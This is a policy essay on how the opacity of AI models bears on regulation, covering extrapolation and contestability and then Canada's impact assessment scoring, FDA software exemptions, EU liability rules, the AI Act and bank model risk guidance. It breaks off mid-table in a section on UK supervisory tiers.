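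AI models often extrapolate. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022), in *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?*, say that a model does this when a new case lies outside the "convex hull" of its training data. A case lies inside the hull if it is a weighted average of training cases, with weights that are zero or more and add up to 1.

Suppose a lender has trained a model on three borrowers. One uses 20 percent of her credit and has a 2-year credit history, another uses 20 percent and has a 20-year history, and a third uses 90 percent and has a 20-year history. A new applicant uses 80 percent and has a 3-year history. Both of her numbers fall within the range of the training data, but she is outside the hull. Any blend of the three borrowers that reaches 80 percent must give the third a weight of 6/7, which makes the blend's credit history at least 17 years long.

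The more features a dataset has, the more ways a new case can fall outside the hull of the training data. Yousefzadeh and Cao found a considerable share of test cases outside the hull even in a dataset with more than a million records and only 23 dimensions. They cite evidence that both people and models make more mistakes when they extrapolate, though the model did not necessarily get those cases wrong. They want operators to report extrapolation to the people affected and to send extreme cases to human experts.

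Their check compares the applicant with the data and does not use the model, so it would flag her whether the lender used a scorecard or a neural network. But only the scorecard would then let a reviewer see whether the points for 80 percent utilisation and a short history add up to a sensible total.

#### Are people any more transparent?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that critics hold machines to a standard people don't meet. A judge can list the factors behind a sentence, but nobody can see how her brain weighed them. Zerilli and colleagues argue that the required level of transparency should depend on what is at stake, whether a person or a machine decides. They would accept tougher rules for machines if they became much more accurate and fair than people, but they don't think opacity alone justifies a double standard.

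This objection compares machines with people, whereas an opacity scale compares machines with each other, but it still matters for such a scale. If a human loan officer is transparent enough, a neural network may be too, and a regulator would then have no reason to review the scorecard less strictly than the network.

One reply is that people are easier to predict, even if we know little about their brains. Tutt gives the example of a robot that obeys an order to darken a room by destroying the light bulbs. A person would switch off the lights or close the curtains, as whoever gave the order could expect. People have a lifetime of practice at predicting each other, but none at predicting a new learning system.

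In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill similarly argues that the hidden processes behind human decisions are stable, much the same in everyone, and relatively safe, whereas AI systems change quickly and their developers train them on different data for different goals. Hill's most extreme example is a system that turns the universe into paper clips to carry out an instruction, which no person would choose to do. A more ordinary example is that people will go on being racist in predictable ways, but an opaque system might discriminate in new ways and hide it better.

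But people may overrate how well they understand each other. Young (2022) reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people are more uneasy about algorithms than about human decision-makers because they mistakenly believe they understand how humans decide. This weakens Hill's reply but doesn't refute it, because prediction doesn't always require understanding. Drivers, for example, can rely on others to stop at a red light without knowing how they think.

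Hill's reply has a different weakness as a basis for ranking methods. Hill allows that there might be no relevant difference between people and opaque AI if opaque AI came in only one kind, changed slowly and had a long record of observation. A bank could come close to this with a neural network that it trained once, left unchanged and monitored for ten years. By Hill's reasoning, that network might deserve less scrutiny than a newer system of the same type, though an opacity scale would rank them equally.

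Unforeseen cases justify safeguards beyond better testing, because testers can't try a case they haven't thought of. A regulator could require the operator of an opaque system to keep it within the tested range, monitor it in use and have people review unusual cases. These duties would make less difference for a scorecard, because a reviewer can work out its full range of behaviour in advance.

### Decisions people can't contest

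Errors and unpredictability would matter even if nobody ever complained about a decision. A further argument concerns the person on the receiving end:

1. People should be able to contest decisions that seriously affect them.
2. They can't do this without knowing the grounds for the decision.
3. An opaque model provides no grounds that they can follow, and a post-hoc explanation may not match what the model did.
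4. So anyone who uses an opaque model for such decisions should have extra duties.

Zerilli and colleagues agree that nobody can appeal a decision without knowing the grounds for it, but they doubt that people state their real grounds. They quote a researcher who says that human credit checkers rely largely on the first few seconds and on how much they like the applicant. A judge who has already settled on a fair outcome may search the precedents until they find a justification.

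They think machines should explain their decisions the way people do, by giving a few important factors and how much each one counted. Methods for producing such explanations already exist. In one example they cite, a driver learns that she would have qualified for the cheapest insurance if 10 percent or less of her driving had been at night. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can help doctors understand a black box and justify the decisions they make with it.

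With this explanation, the driver can ask the insurer to correct her record and run the model again if she drives at night much less than the record shows. Nobody needs to read the model to see whether the price changes. For mistakes of fact, an opaque method may be almost as easy to contest as a transparent one.

A less interpretable method makes the rule itself harder to contest. Suppose the driver is a nurse who thinks it unfair to charge more for driving to a night shift. A regulator could order an insurer with a points table to delete the row for night driving, but a neural network has no such row. Even if the insurer removed night driving from the inputs, the network might infer it from other information about her.

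This also limits the comparison with judges. A judge's stated reason may not be her real motive, but she is answerable for it. If a higher court rejects that reason, it may overturn her decision, and she may have to decide the case again without relying on it. A court's rejection of a post-hoc explanation doesn't change how the network works.

Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, compares opaque AI with human experts. A patient can't fully follow her doctor's reasoning without similar training, yet she can reasonably trust the doctor. Ross suggests that transparency is mainly a way to establish trust, and that people might establish trust by other means. But a patient who doubts her doctor can ask another doctor to check the reasoning. Ross acknowledges that for very complex models, nobody, including the engineers, may know how much each piece of information mattered.

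People don't always want reasons. *Competition and Consumer Protection in the 21st Century Hearings* (2019), from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, cites a survey in which only 25 percent of US internet users thought it more important for a diagnostic app to explain its diagnosis than to be correct. Patients mostly want to know what is wrong with them, but an applicant who was denied a loan may want reasons so that she can dispute the decision.

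The Center for Data Innovation argues that the law should require explanations for algorithmic decisions only where it also requires them for human decisions, as it does when lenders refuse credit. Even this neutral rule would require more of lenders that use opaque methods, because a lender using a neural network would also need evidence that its post-hoc reasons were accurate.

Better testing doesn't solve this problem, because an applicant who learns that the model is wrong 1.5 percent of the time still doesn't know whether it was wrong about her. The argument therefore supports extra scrutiny of whether the stated reasons are true and whether people can use them to challenge a decision. It applies only to decisions that people ought to be able to contest, which would include a refused mortgage but not a film recommendation.

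### Who should pay for what nobody knows

The remaining argument is about fairness between the operator of a system and everyone else:

1. The operator chose an opaque method and could often have used a more understandable one.
2. The operator gains from the choice and is in the best position to find out how the system behaves.
3. People who gain by leaving others in the dark should bear the cost.
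4. So the operator should pay for the extra investigation, or for harm that nobody can explain.

Bathaee's shifted burden of proof applies this idea in court. *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) best supports the first premise. Kroll, a computer scientist, says that opacity results from choices by the people who control a system. He calls it malpractice for them to apply a learning method to data without considering what the results should capture. He also objects to treating a system's effects as unforeseeable, because this excuses its failures in advance.

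Yet Kroll also argues that no system is wholly inscrutable, which is an objection to ranking methods by opacity. Reviewers can ask what a system is for, which alternatives its designers rejected and how they decided it was good enough to use. They can also measure what it does. Although the formula behind COMPAS was secret, ProPublica, a news organisation, found that it wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees. Aircraft makers also give strong guarantees of safety, even though aircraft contain very complex systems.

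If Kroll is right, a regulator might do better to demand good records from everyone. A bank could document every choice behind its neural network, while a rival uses a scorecard from a vendor that kept no records. Reviewers might have more unanswered questions about the scorecard, such as who built it, why, and with which borrowers' data.

But Kroll concedes that the people who need design records for a review generally can't get them, and that audits can't guarantee to reveal a system's full mechanism. He also says learned systems are generally hard to understand at that level. Even with perfect records of why the bank chose a network, reviewers wouldn't know how the network would treat the applicant with 80 percent utilisation and a 3-year history. Someone would still have to investigate, and it seems fair for the bank to pay. Still, his objection suggests that the cost should depend on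 how much is unknown about a system, which the type of method only partly determines.

The argument is weaker when other people gain most from the opaque method. The Center for Data Innovation gives the example of self-driving cars, where even a slight loss of accuracy could be enormously dangerous. If a hospital chose an opaque system because it missed fewer cancers, its patients would benefit most. Charging the hospital for that choice might push it towards a worse system, so there is a case for using public money to cover some of the cost. A lender that uses a neural network to increase its profits has a weaker claim to that money.

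Fairness about costs doesn't determine how much scrutiny a system needs. A regulator could require the same tests for every lender and still make each one pay for its own. But paying for tests would affect which model lenders choose. In the invented example, the opaque model matches the transparent one only after enough testing to raise d from 30 to 73 percent. A lender paying for those tests would weigh their cost against the opaque model's extra half a percentage point of accuracy.

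## Which laws and government rules already count opacity?

Several government rules already take opacity into account. Canada's federal government adds points for opacity on a questionnaire about automated decisions. In the United States, some medical software is exempt from regulation as a device only if a doctor can check the basis of its advice. A new European Union directive makes it easier for injured people to win in court when a product is too complex for them to prove what went wrong. The EU's AI Act grades systems mainly by use, but it requires the riskier ones to be clear enough for their users to understand. Bank and insurance supervisors have separate rules for the models that financial firms use.

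### Canada adds points

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using an automated decision system. The form comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the central agency that writes administrative rules for other departments. Under the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the assessment result determines which safeguards a department must apply.

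The current form, set out in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (May 2026), has 65 questions about risk. Departments used to fill in a shorter one with 51 questions, which an older edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes. The maximum points for each area are:

| Area | Shorter form | Current form |
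|---|---|---|
| Project | 27 | 22 |
| System | 0 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 6 | 15 |
| Decision | 7 | 8 |
| Impact | 42 | 52 |
| Data | 44 | 55 |
| Total | 126 | 169 |

A department divides its score by the total. A result of up to 25 percent puts the system at Level I (little to no impact), 26 to 50 percent at Level II, 51 to 75 percent at Level III, and above 75 percent at Level IV.

Two yes-or-no questions in Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment deal directly with opacity. A department states whether the algorithm "will be a (trade) secret" and whether its process "will be difficult to interpret or to explain" (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 2025). These questions correspond roughly to two of Burrell's sources of opacity, deliberate secrecy and the mismatch between trained models and human reasoning.

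On the shorter form, the two opacity questions made up the whole algorithm area and together could add up to 6 points, or 4.8 percent of the maximum score. The area now carries up to 15 points, or 8.9 percent, but the opacity questions account for only some of those points. The rest come from questions covering other topics, such as whether the system keeps learning in use and whether it considers protected characteristics.

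According to the World Privacy Forum (2024), the Secretariat sets the points for each question by judging how significant it is compared with the others. The 8.9 percent therefore reflects officials' judgement rather than a measurement of how much risk opacity adds.

#### What a few points can change

Suppose a department runs a benefits system on readable rules, and the system scores 38 points, none of them in the algorithm area. That is 22.5 percent, or Level I. The department then switches to a model that its staff can't easily follow, which adds 8 algorithm points. This raises the total to 46, or 27.2 percent, and moves the system to Level II.

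Two published assessments show what that move would involve, at least under version 0.10.0 of the form. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* lists the duties at Level I, and IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), from Canada's immigration department, lists those at Level II. A department that moves up must do several new things:

- It must consult at least one qualified expert, for instance from a university, and publish the review or a summary. Alternatively, it can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.
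- It must post a plain-language notice about the system wherever it provides the service.
- It must give an explanation to each person whom it refuses a benefit or service, including the main factors behind the decision. At Level I, a general published explanation of common results is enough.
- It must examine how the project affects people according to gender and other aspects of identity.
- It must document how the system is designed and how it works.

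Neither level requires anyone to approve the system before use, and both allow decisions without direct human involvement.

The outside review and the individual explanation both suit an opaque system. But the department must find the grounds for each refusal in a model it has rated as hard to explain, and Level II does not require it to choose a simpler one.

The 8 points had this effect only because the system was already near the boundary. If it had started at 20 points, it would have gone to 28, or 16.6 percent, and stayed at Level I. Opacity alone can't bring strict review, because even all 15 algorithm points, with none elsewhere on the form, would leave a system at Level I. A readable system can still face strict review, since one with no algorithm points could score 154, or 91 percent, and reach Level IV.

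A department can also cancel the effect of the 8 points. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover its efforts to reduce the risks. If it earns at least 80 percent of those points, its risk score falls by 15 percent. The benefits system would drop from 46 points to 39.1, or 23.1 percent of the maximum, and return to Level I. Some of these questions concern opacity, such as whether the system can produce reasons for its decisions, but others concern privacy, data quality and consultation, so good privacy work could help make up for a model that nobody can interpret.

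The Secretariat's own hiring pilot benefited from this deduction. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a plan to use Knockri, a product that automatically scores job candidates' interview answers. The project scored 33 of 126 points (26.2 percent), which is in the range for Level II. It earned 37 of the 46 mitigation points then available, the minimum needed for the deduction. The deduction lowered its score to 28 points (22.2 percent), which placed it in Level I.

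#### The department answers for itself

Employment and Social Development Canada used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to reduce a backlog in employment insurance. When new information about a claim arrives, an officer has to recalculate the benefit, and the department gets about 300,000 of these recalculations a year. For old claims, the model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the claims where it expects no change.

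Employment and Social Development Canada said on the form that the process would not be difficult to interpret or explain. Later on the same form, it said the system could not produce reasons for its decisions when required. These answers are hard to reconcile. The department may have meant that an engineer can describe how a random forest works in general, but that doesn't explain why the forest closed a particular claim.

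The project scored 30 of 126 points, or 23.8 percent, and stayed at Level I. Three more points would have taken it to 26.2 percent and Level II. The two opacity questions were worth 6 points together, so a different answer to them might have changed the level.

The department says the worst outcome is that the model marks a claim as unchanged when the claimant is owed more. Officers check a random sample of these claims and fully recalculate a claim if the client asks about it. But Level I requires no notice, so an underpaid claimant may have no reason to ask. The department says the model correctly identifies claims with no change 90 percent of the time. That figure doesn't show how many of the claimants whose claims it closes are underpaid.

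IRCC also answered "No" to both opacity questions for tools that sort work permit applications and approve the eligibility of routine ones. The answer about interpretation seems fair, because staff wrote all the rules without machine learning. But the department says it may withhold the rules from the public to protect the integrity of the immigration system, so they could be as opaque to an applicant as a neural network. IRCC may have taken "(trade) secret" to mean only commercial secrets, a reading the brackets allow.

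The work permit tools scored 52 points, or 41.3 percent, which put them at Level II. They got 4 points for each of three factors, which were very high stakes, decisions that need judgement and the use of several data sources. So a set of hand-written rules needed outside review, while a random forest did not, even though the rules can't refuse anyone and an officer makes the final decision.

Departments don't have to find out how opaque their systems are, either. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells them to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is backwards for a question about opacity, because a team that bought a program and doesn't know how it works gets the same score as a team that can follow every step.

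Peer reviewers could correct such answers, because they check the assessment itself as well as the technical documents. But the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2025) requires peer review only from Level II upwards. A department that stays at Level I because it underrates its system's opacity therefore avoids the review most likely to catch the mistake. It must still publish the completed form, which lets outsiders notice contradictions like the one about the random forest.

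The newer questions about the type of model would not help a reviewer much in judging opacity. Departments now state whether their model is discriminative, meaning it estimates the chance of an outcome directly from the inputs, or generative, meaning it learns what each group looks like and works out which group a new case resembles. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat gives naive Bayes, one of the simplest methods in machine learning, as an example of a generative model. For a loan, a reviewer could do the naive Bayes calculation by hand, by adding up the same weights of evidence that go into a points scorecard, each with a coefficient of 1, plus a constant for how common default is.

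Decision trees and regression count as discriminative, and so would a deep neural network that sorts applicants into good and bad risks. The form also separates deterministic models from probabilistic ones, but a trained network could count as deterministic, which is the same problem as with Tutt's Type 0. A question about whether the algorithm follows human-made rules or patterns found in data comes closer to measuring opacity, but it would still group a scorecard fitted to past loans with a neural network.

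### Medical software that a doctor can check

In the United States, opacity can affect whether the FDA regulates a program at all. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some software out of the legal definition of a medical device. A program that supports clinical decisions falls outside the definition if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as heart tracings.
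- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the intention is not for her to "rely primarily" on them in deciding about a patient.

A program that fails any of these conditions can be a device, which the FDA regulates according to risk. Many low-risk devices need no review before sale, while the riskiest need full approval. Opacity therefore helps determine whether the FDA oversees a program, but the strictness of that oversight depends on the possible harm. The FDA may also bring an excluded program back under its authority if it finds that the program is reasonably likely to have serious consequences for health.

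Suppose one program suggests blood thinners by adding up points for age, high blood pressure and earlier strokes, and cites a study for each item. A doctor can redo the sum and read the studies, so this program should easily meet the last condition. It is much less clear whether a neural network that makes the same suggestion by processing the patient's whole record would meet it.

The FDA's guidance on the subject, which it finalised in September 2022 and revised in January 2026, relies heavily on documentation. It recommends that makers describe in plain language what the software is for, what inputs it needs, what logic or methods it uses, what data its developers relied on and how it performed in validation. It also recommends that the software alert the doctor to missing or unusual patient information.

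A company could write all of this about a neural network. The doctor would then know which patients the developers trained it on and how often it was right, but she still couldn't follow how it got from this patient's record to recommending a blood thinner. If such a description counts as "the basis", a company can meet the requirement by documenting its software well. Otherwise, the method itself must be interpretable, and most neural networks would fail.

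#### Objections to the gate

The exclusion doesn't consistently favour software that people can understand. A published formula that analyses a heart tracing is still a device, even if a cardiologist can easily follow it, because it fails the condition about signals. The 2022 guidance also treated software that gives a risk score for a specific disease as a device, even when a doctor could check the arithmetic. The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, petitioned the FDA in 2023 to withdraw that guidance, arguing that the agency had made the exclusion narrower than Congress wrote it.

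The FDA relaxed part of its position in the 2026 revision. It said it did not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The doctor must still be able to review the basis for the recommendation.

A tired doctor with forty patients may accept each recommendation without opening the explanation, but the statute concerns how the maker intends her to use the software. The FDA recognises part of this problem and treats software for urgent decisions as a device, partly because the doctor has too little time to consider anything else. The same program could therefore count as a device in an emergency room but not in a clinic.

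In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues argue that a post-hoc explanation of a black box gives doctors a false sense of understanding and may not make the system any safer, and that regulators should look to clinical trials instead of explanations. This is a serious problem for the gate, because a company that wants to avoid FDA review has a reason to attach an explanation tool to an opaque model.

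#### Price's alternative

The law professor W. Nicholson Price II proposed a different approach in *Regulating Black-Box Medicine* (2017). He gives the example of an opaque algorithm that recommends insulin doses for patients with diabetes. Nobody can check its recommendations against an understood mechanism. The FDA's traditional review before sale, however, is slow and rigid for software that developers may want to keep updating, and Price fears that applying that review in full would stifle useful algorithms.

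He would have the FDA review such software more flexibly and require developers to disclose the information behind it. Hospitals, doctors and insurers could then evaluate algorithms and report how they perform in practice. For the insulin program, a hospital might compare the recommended doses with patients' blood sugar over the following hours. If patients over 80 repeatedly had dangerously low readings, the hospital could alert the developer and the FDA even if no one knew why the algorithm recommended too much insulin.

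Price proposes monitoring opaque systems for longer, whereas the Cures Act subjects them to FDA oversight from the start. His approach fits the argument that testing before sale can't cover every case. It also avoids rewarding companies for superficial explanations, because the evidence comes from patients' outcomes.

But it requires hospitals to keep good records and to have staff who can analyse them. A large teaching hospital may manage that, but a small rural one probably can't. Insurers might also prefer an algorithm that saves money to one that works slightly better. Insulin is also an easy case, because blood sugar responds within hours. If a program that recommends cancer screening missed people, doctors might not find out for years.

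### Easier proof for people injured in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), like Bathaee's scheme, applies after harm has occurred, but it starts from a different rule, under which makers are already liable for defective products whether or not they were careless. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

The directive explicitly treats software as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the previous 1985 directive.

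Suppose an insulin pump uses a neural network to choose each dose, and a patient ends up in hospital with dangerously low blood sugar. Article 10 could help her in several ways:

- If a court orders the maker to disclose relevant evidence and it fails to do so, the court presumes that the pump was defective.
- The court presumes the same if she shows that the pump broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
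- If she establishes a defect, and her injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury.
- If the maker has disclosed its evidence and she still faces "excessive difficulties, in particular due to technical or scientific complexity" in proving the defect, the causal link or both, the court must presume what she can't prove, provided she shows that it is likely.

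The presumption about complexity deals most directly with opacity. Suppose the maker hands over its logs and test results, but no expert can tell why the network produced those doses. The patient might still show that the pump gave her more insulin than her doctor's plan allowed on three nights, and that other users had similar episodes. If that makes a defect likely, the court must presume one. The maker can rebut the presumption, for instance by proving that she had entered a meal she didn't eat.

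If the pump used a published formula, an expert could put the logged readings into the formula and check whether the dose was right. The patient would then need a presumption less, because she could probably prove her case without one. So the directive tries to prevent the choice of an opaque method from making the pump's maker harder to sue, but it doesn't penalise the maker for that choice.

A judge decides case by case whether the difficulties are excessive, without using an opacity scale. The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, list machine learning among the factors that can make a case complex, along with causal links that the claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. Under the recitals, she has to argue that the difficulties exist but doesn't have to prove them, so she doesn't need to hire an expert to establish them.

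Without a scale, a company may find it hard to know in advance whether its model is complex enough to trigger the presumption, and courts in different countries may disagree. The presumption could also apply to a pharmaceutical case with no AI involved, since the recitals mention the difficulty of linking a drug to a later illness.

Opacity could occasionally help the maker instead. The directive lets a company escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, although member states can remove this defence in some circumstances. The maker of the pump might claim that nobody could have found a flaw in its neural network. But if ordinary testing would have revealed the excessive doses, it shouldn't matter that nobody could have found the flaw by reading the weights.

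The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss or corruption of data, but not purely financial losses or discrimination. It would therefore not help someone whose loan application was wrongly rejected by a neural network.

#### The proposal that might have covered the loan

The European Commission tried to fill part of that gap in 2022 by proposing an AI Liability Directive. It dealt with fault-based claims, which can cover other kinds of loss where national law allows. If a claimant showed that a company had breached a relevant duty and that the breach had probably influenced the AI system's output, the court could presume that the breach had caused that output.

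The proposal took into account both how an AI system was used and how opaque it was. For uses that the AI Act classes as high-risk, the presumption would have applied unless the company showed that the claimant could reasonably get enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. For other uses, it would have applied only if the court found the link excessively difficult for the claimant to prove. A refused borrower would have started with the stronger protection, since credit scoring is a high-risk use, while someone suing over an ordinary shopping app would first have had to convince the court that the link was too difficult to prove.

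The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. People who suffer purely financial harm from an opaque system therefore still depend on national law and the evidence it lets them obtain.

### The AI Act's grading by use

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) applies to AI used in lending before anyone sues over a refused loan. It bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and sets its heaviest duties for listed high-risk uses, including hiring, education, policing and assessing a person's creditworthiness. Many other systems face only a duty to tell people they are dealing with AI, or no special duties.

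Within these classes, a bank's duties don't depend on the method it chooses. The high-risk duties wouldn't apply to a neural network that recommended articles on the bank's website, however hard the network was to interpret.

A system's method does affect whether the Act covers it. The Act applies to systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people. A lender's points table would probably fall outside the Act if staff wrote every row by hand, but might fall inside it if the lender fitted the table to past loans. This works somewhat like a test for opacity, because hand-written rules are often easier to follow, but it can exclude a large, complicated set of hand-written rules and include a short scorecard. Canada's form doesn't have this gap, since IRCC had to complete it for tools that involved no machine learning.

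According to the Act's recitals, its transparency duties respond to concerns about the opacity and complexity of some AI systems. Under Article 13, a high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Deployers are the organisations that use a system, such as the bank. The developer must also supply instructions covering the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where relevant, the information needed to explain its output. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its limits and interpret its output correctly.

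These duties are formally the same for every credit model, but they are harder to meet for an opaque one. A scorecard's developer can give the bank the table of points, while a neural network's developer has to find another way to help loan officers interpret a score, and decide whether a post-hoc tool such as SHAP is good enough. Article 13 refers to interpreting the output, not the model, which suggests that such a tool might be enough. But "sufficiently" is open to interpretation, and a strict regulator could decide that an explanation doesn't make the output interpretable if it changes with small changes in the data.

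For most high-risk systems, Article 86 also lets a person who suffers a serious adverse effect from a decision ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right depends on how the system is used and how the decision affects the person, so a refused applicant has it whether the bank used a scorecard or a neural network. Unlike Canada's form, the Act doesn't require a system to be rated riskier for its opacity before the person can get a better explanation.

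General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have no single use to grade, so the Act grades them by capability, using training computation as a rough guide. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

A common estimate for the training computation of a language model is:

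operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the pieces of words in its training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Doubling the parameters would raise the total to about 1.2 × 10²⁵ and put the model above the threshold. Its developer would then have to reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft and evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave.

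Neither model has a table that a reviewer could read. The larger one gets more scrutiny because it can probably do more, although its developer can argue that it doesn't pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, based on criteria such as its size, benchmark performance, autonomy and how many people and businesses use it. The Act doesn't list interpretability among these criteria.

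## How do bank and insurance supervisors weigh opacity?

The AI Act's duties for credit scoring mainly protect applicants. Bank supervisors have long worried that a bank could lose a lot of money by trusting a bad model. They deal with this risk through model risk management, a set of routines that large banks had before they used much machine learning.

A bank first makes an inventory of the models it uses for tasks such as pricing loans, detecting fraud and estimating losses. It then puts each model in a tier according to how much risk it poses. The tier determines how thoroughly and how often people who didn't build the model must check it, a process bankers call validation.

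The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) divides validation into three parts. Validators assess the model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design and assumptions make sense. They compare its outputs with what later happened, and they keep monitoring it as customers and markets change.

Opacity mostly affects how validators examine a model's theory. A validator can question each row of a lender's scorecard, but with a neural network she has to rely more on comparing predicted defaults with actual ones. The Federal Reserve accepts that for some models "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical than examining the theory. Opacity can therefore change the kind of checks validators do as well as the amount.

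### The United States puts materiality first

From 2011 until April 2026, the main American guidance on model risk was SR 11-7, a letter that the Federal Reserve issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Under the letter, model risk rose with a model's complexity, the uncertainty of its inputs and assumptions, how widely the bank used it and how much harm it could do. Opacity wasn't a separate factor, and banks designed their own risk tiers.

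The two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation have replaced that letter with SR 26-2. Under the new guidance, a bank considers a model's "inherent risk" separately from its materiality. Inherent risk depends on the model's assumptions, complexity, inputs and data. Materiality combines exposure, such as the size of the loan portfolio the model affects, with purpose, such as meeting a regulatory requirement.

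Bank supervision puts materiality before opacity. If a bank decides that a model is immaterial, it may only need to list the model, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material. That decision doesn't depend on complexity, so opacity alone can't bring an immaterial model under close review. Opacity can lead to more rigorous testing of a material model, because the Federal Reserve says that effective testing is as rigorous as the model's complexity and materiality require.

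Complexity is only a rough proxy for opacity, though. A bank could reasonably call a scorecard with 60 rows more complex than one with 10, even though a validator can read both. The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so, like the AI Act, it does not cover long, tangled sets of hand-written rules.

The agencies also say they won't criticise a bank for not following the guidance, which they expect to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The OCC (2025) had already told community banks that they needn't validate their models every year and could set the frequency according to their risks, their business, and the complexity and extent of their model use. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026)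 also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance for examiners on credit scoring models.

#### The most opaque models get different treatment

SR 26-2 doesn't apply to generative AI, such as the language models behind chatbots, or to agentic AI, which takes actions on its own. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving". According to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026), the president of the American Bankers Association welcomed the exclusion, saying the old guidance had created a lot of uncertainty because it predated generative AI.

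The guidance that takes complexity into account covers a boosted-tree model for car loans but not a language model that is much harder to follow. In November 2026, the OCC (2026) published a separate framework to help its examiners review such systems. It calls them "Super Intelligence", the US government's current term for what it used to call artificial intelligence.

The OCC suggests that banks could classify these systems by their possible consequences, how much agency people hand over to them and the degree of human oversight, "rather than the technical sophistication". For example, it says a simple rules-based agent that can start payments might be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. An opacity scale would rank the drafting model as the riskier of the two.

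Supervisors still give opacity some weight. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists explainability and whether a decision can be reversed among nine factors a bank could consider. It also reports the OCC's concern that opacity can make it harder to explain an outcome or notice that the bank has broken a rule.

Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes the framework's four sample tiers, which range from Tier 4, for tools that people control and that expose no customer or financial data, to Tier 1, for systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or finances. A drafting assistant that nobody can interpret could stay in Tier 4. But according to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, the OCC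 doesn't require a scoring formula or tie particular controls to each tier, so an examiner could give explainability more weight.

### Britain rates materiality and complexity

The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, uses opacity more explicitly. Its *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), usually known as SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 and covers banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Under these principles, each model gets a rating for materiality and another for complexity.

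Materiality covers the amount of money or number of customers involved, the model's purpose and its possible effect on the bank's solvency. Complexity covers the data, the choice of method, how hard the model is to implement and how much the bank uses it. "Where necessary", especially for newly advanced techniques, a bank may also consider the model's "interpretability, explainability, transparency" and the chance of bias.

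The regulator defines interpretability as how easy it is to predict what a model will do, which it equates with how well people can understand the cause of a decision. It defines explainability as how well people can understand the model's workings in non-technical terms.

The first definition covers both predicting a model's decisions and knowing what causes them. After monitoring an unchanged neural network for ten years, a bank's staff might predict its decisions quite well without knowing their causes. The bank would call the network fairly interpretable if it emphasised prediction, but not if it emphasised causes.

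The Prudential Regulation Authority says it would expect higher model risk where a complex model is hard to explain in non-technical terms, or where its output is hard to anticipate. But it says only that banks "may" include interpretability when they rate a model's complexity. Seven respondents to the draft had objected that the section on tiers was too prescriptive and listed too many factors. In its response, *PS6/23* (2023), the regulator kept the requirement for at least one measure of complexity but let banks choose which factors go into it.

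A bank could therefore measure complexity by the number of inputs. It would then rate a scorecard with 17 characteristics as more complex than a neural network with 10 inputs, even though the scorecard is much easier to follow. The bank might argue that it had complied, since it had a measure of complexity.

SS1/23 also covers a risk that a model's tier might not reflect. Banks should record the range of data they used to fit each model and assume more risk when they use the model outside that range. The Prudential Regulation Authority counts how the inputs vary together as part of the range. The earlier applicant's 80 percent credit use and 3-year history were each within the range of the training data, but the combination was not. A bank can check for this without interpreting the model.

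#### Two models in an invented matrix

The regulator doesn't prescribe a way to combine the two ratings. A bank might use this matrix, in which Tier 1 gets the strictest validation:

| | Low complexity | High complexity |
|---|---|---|
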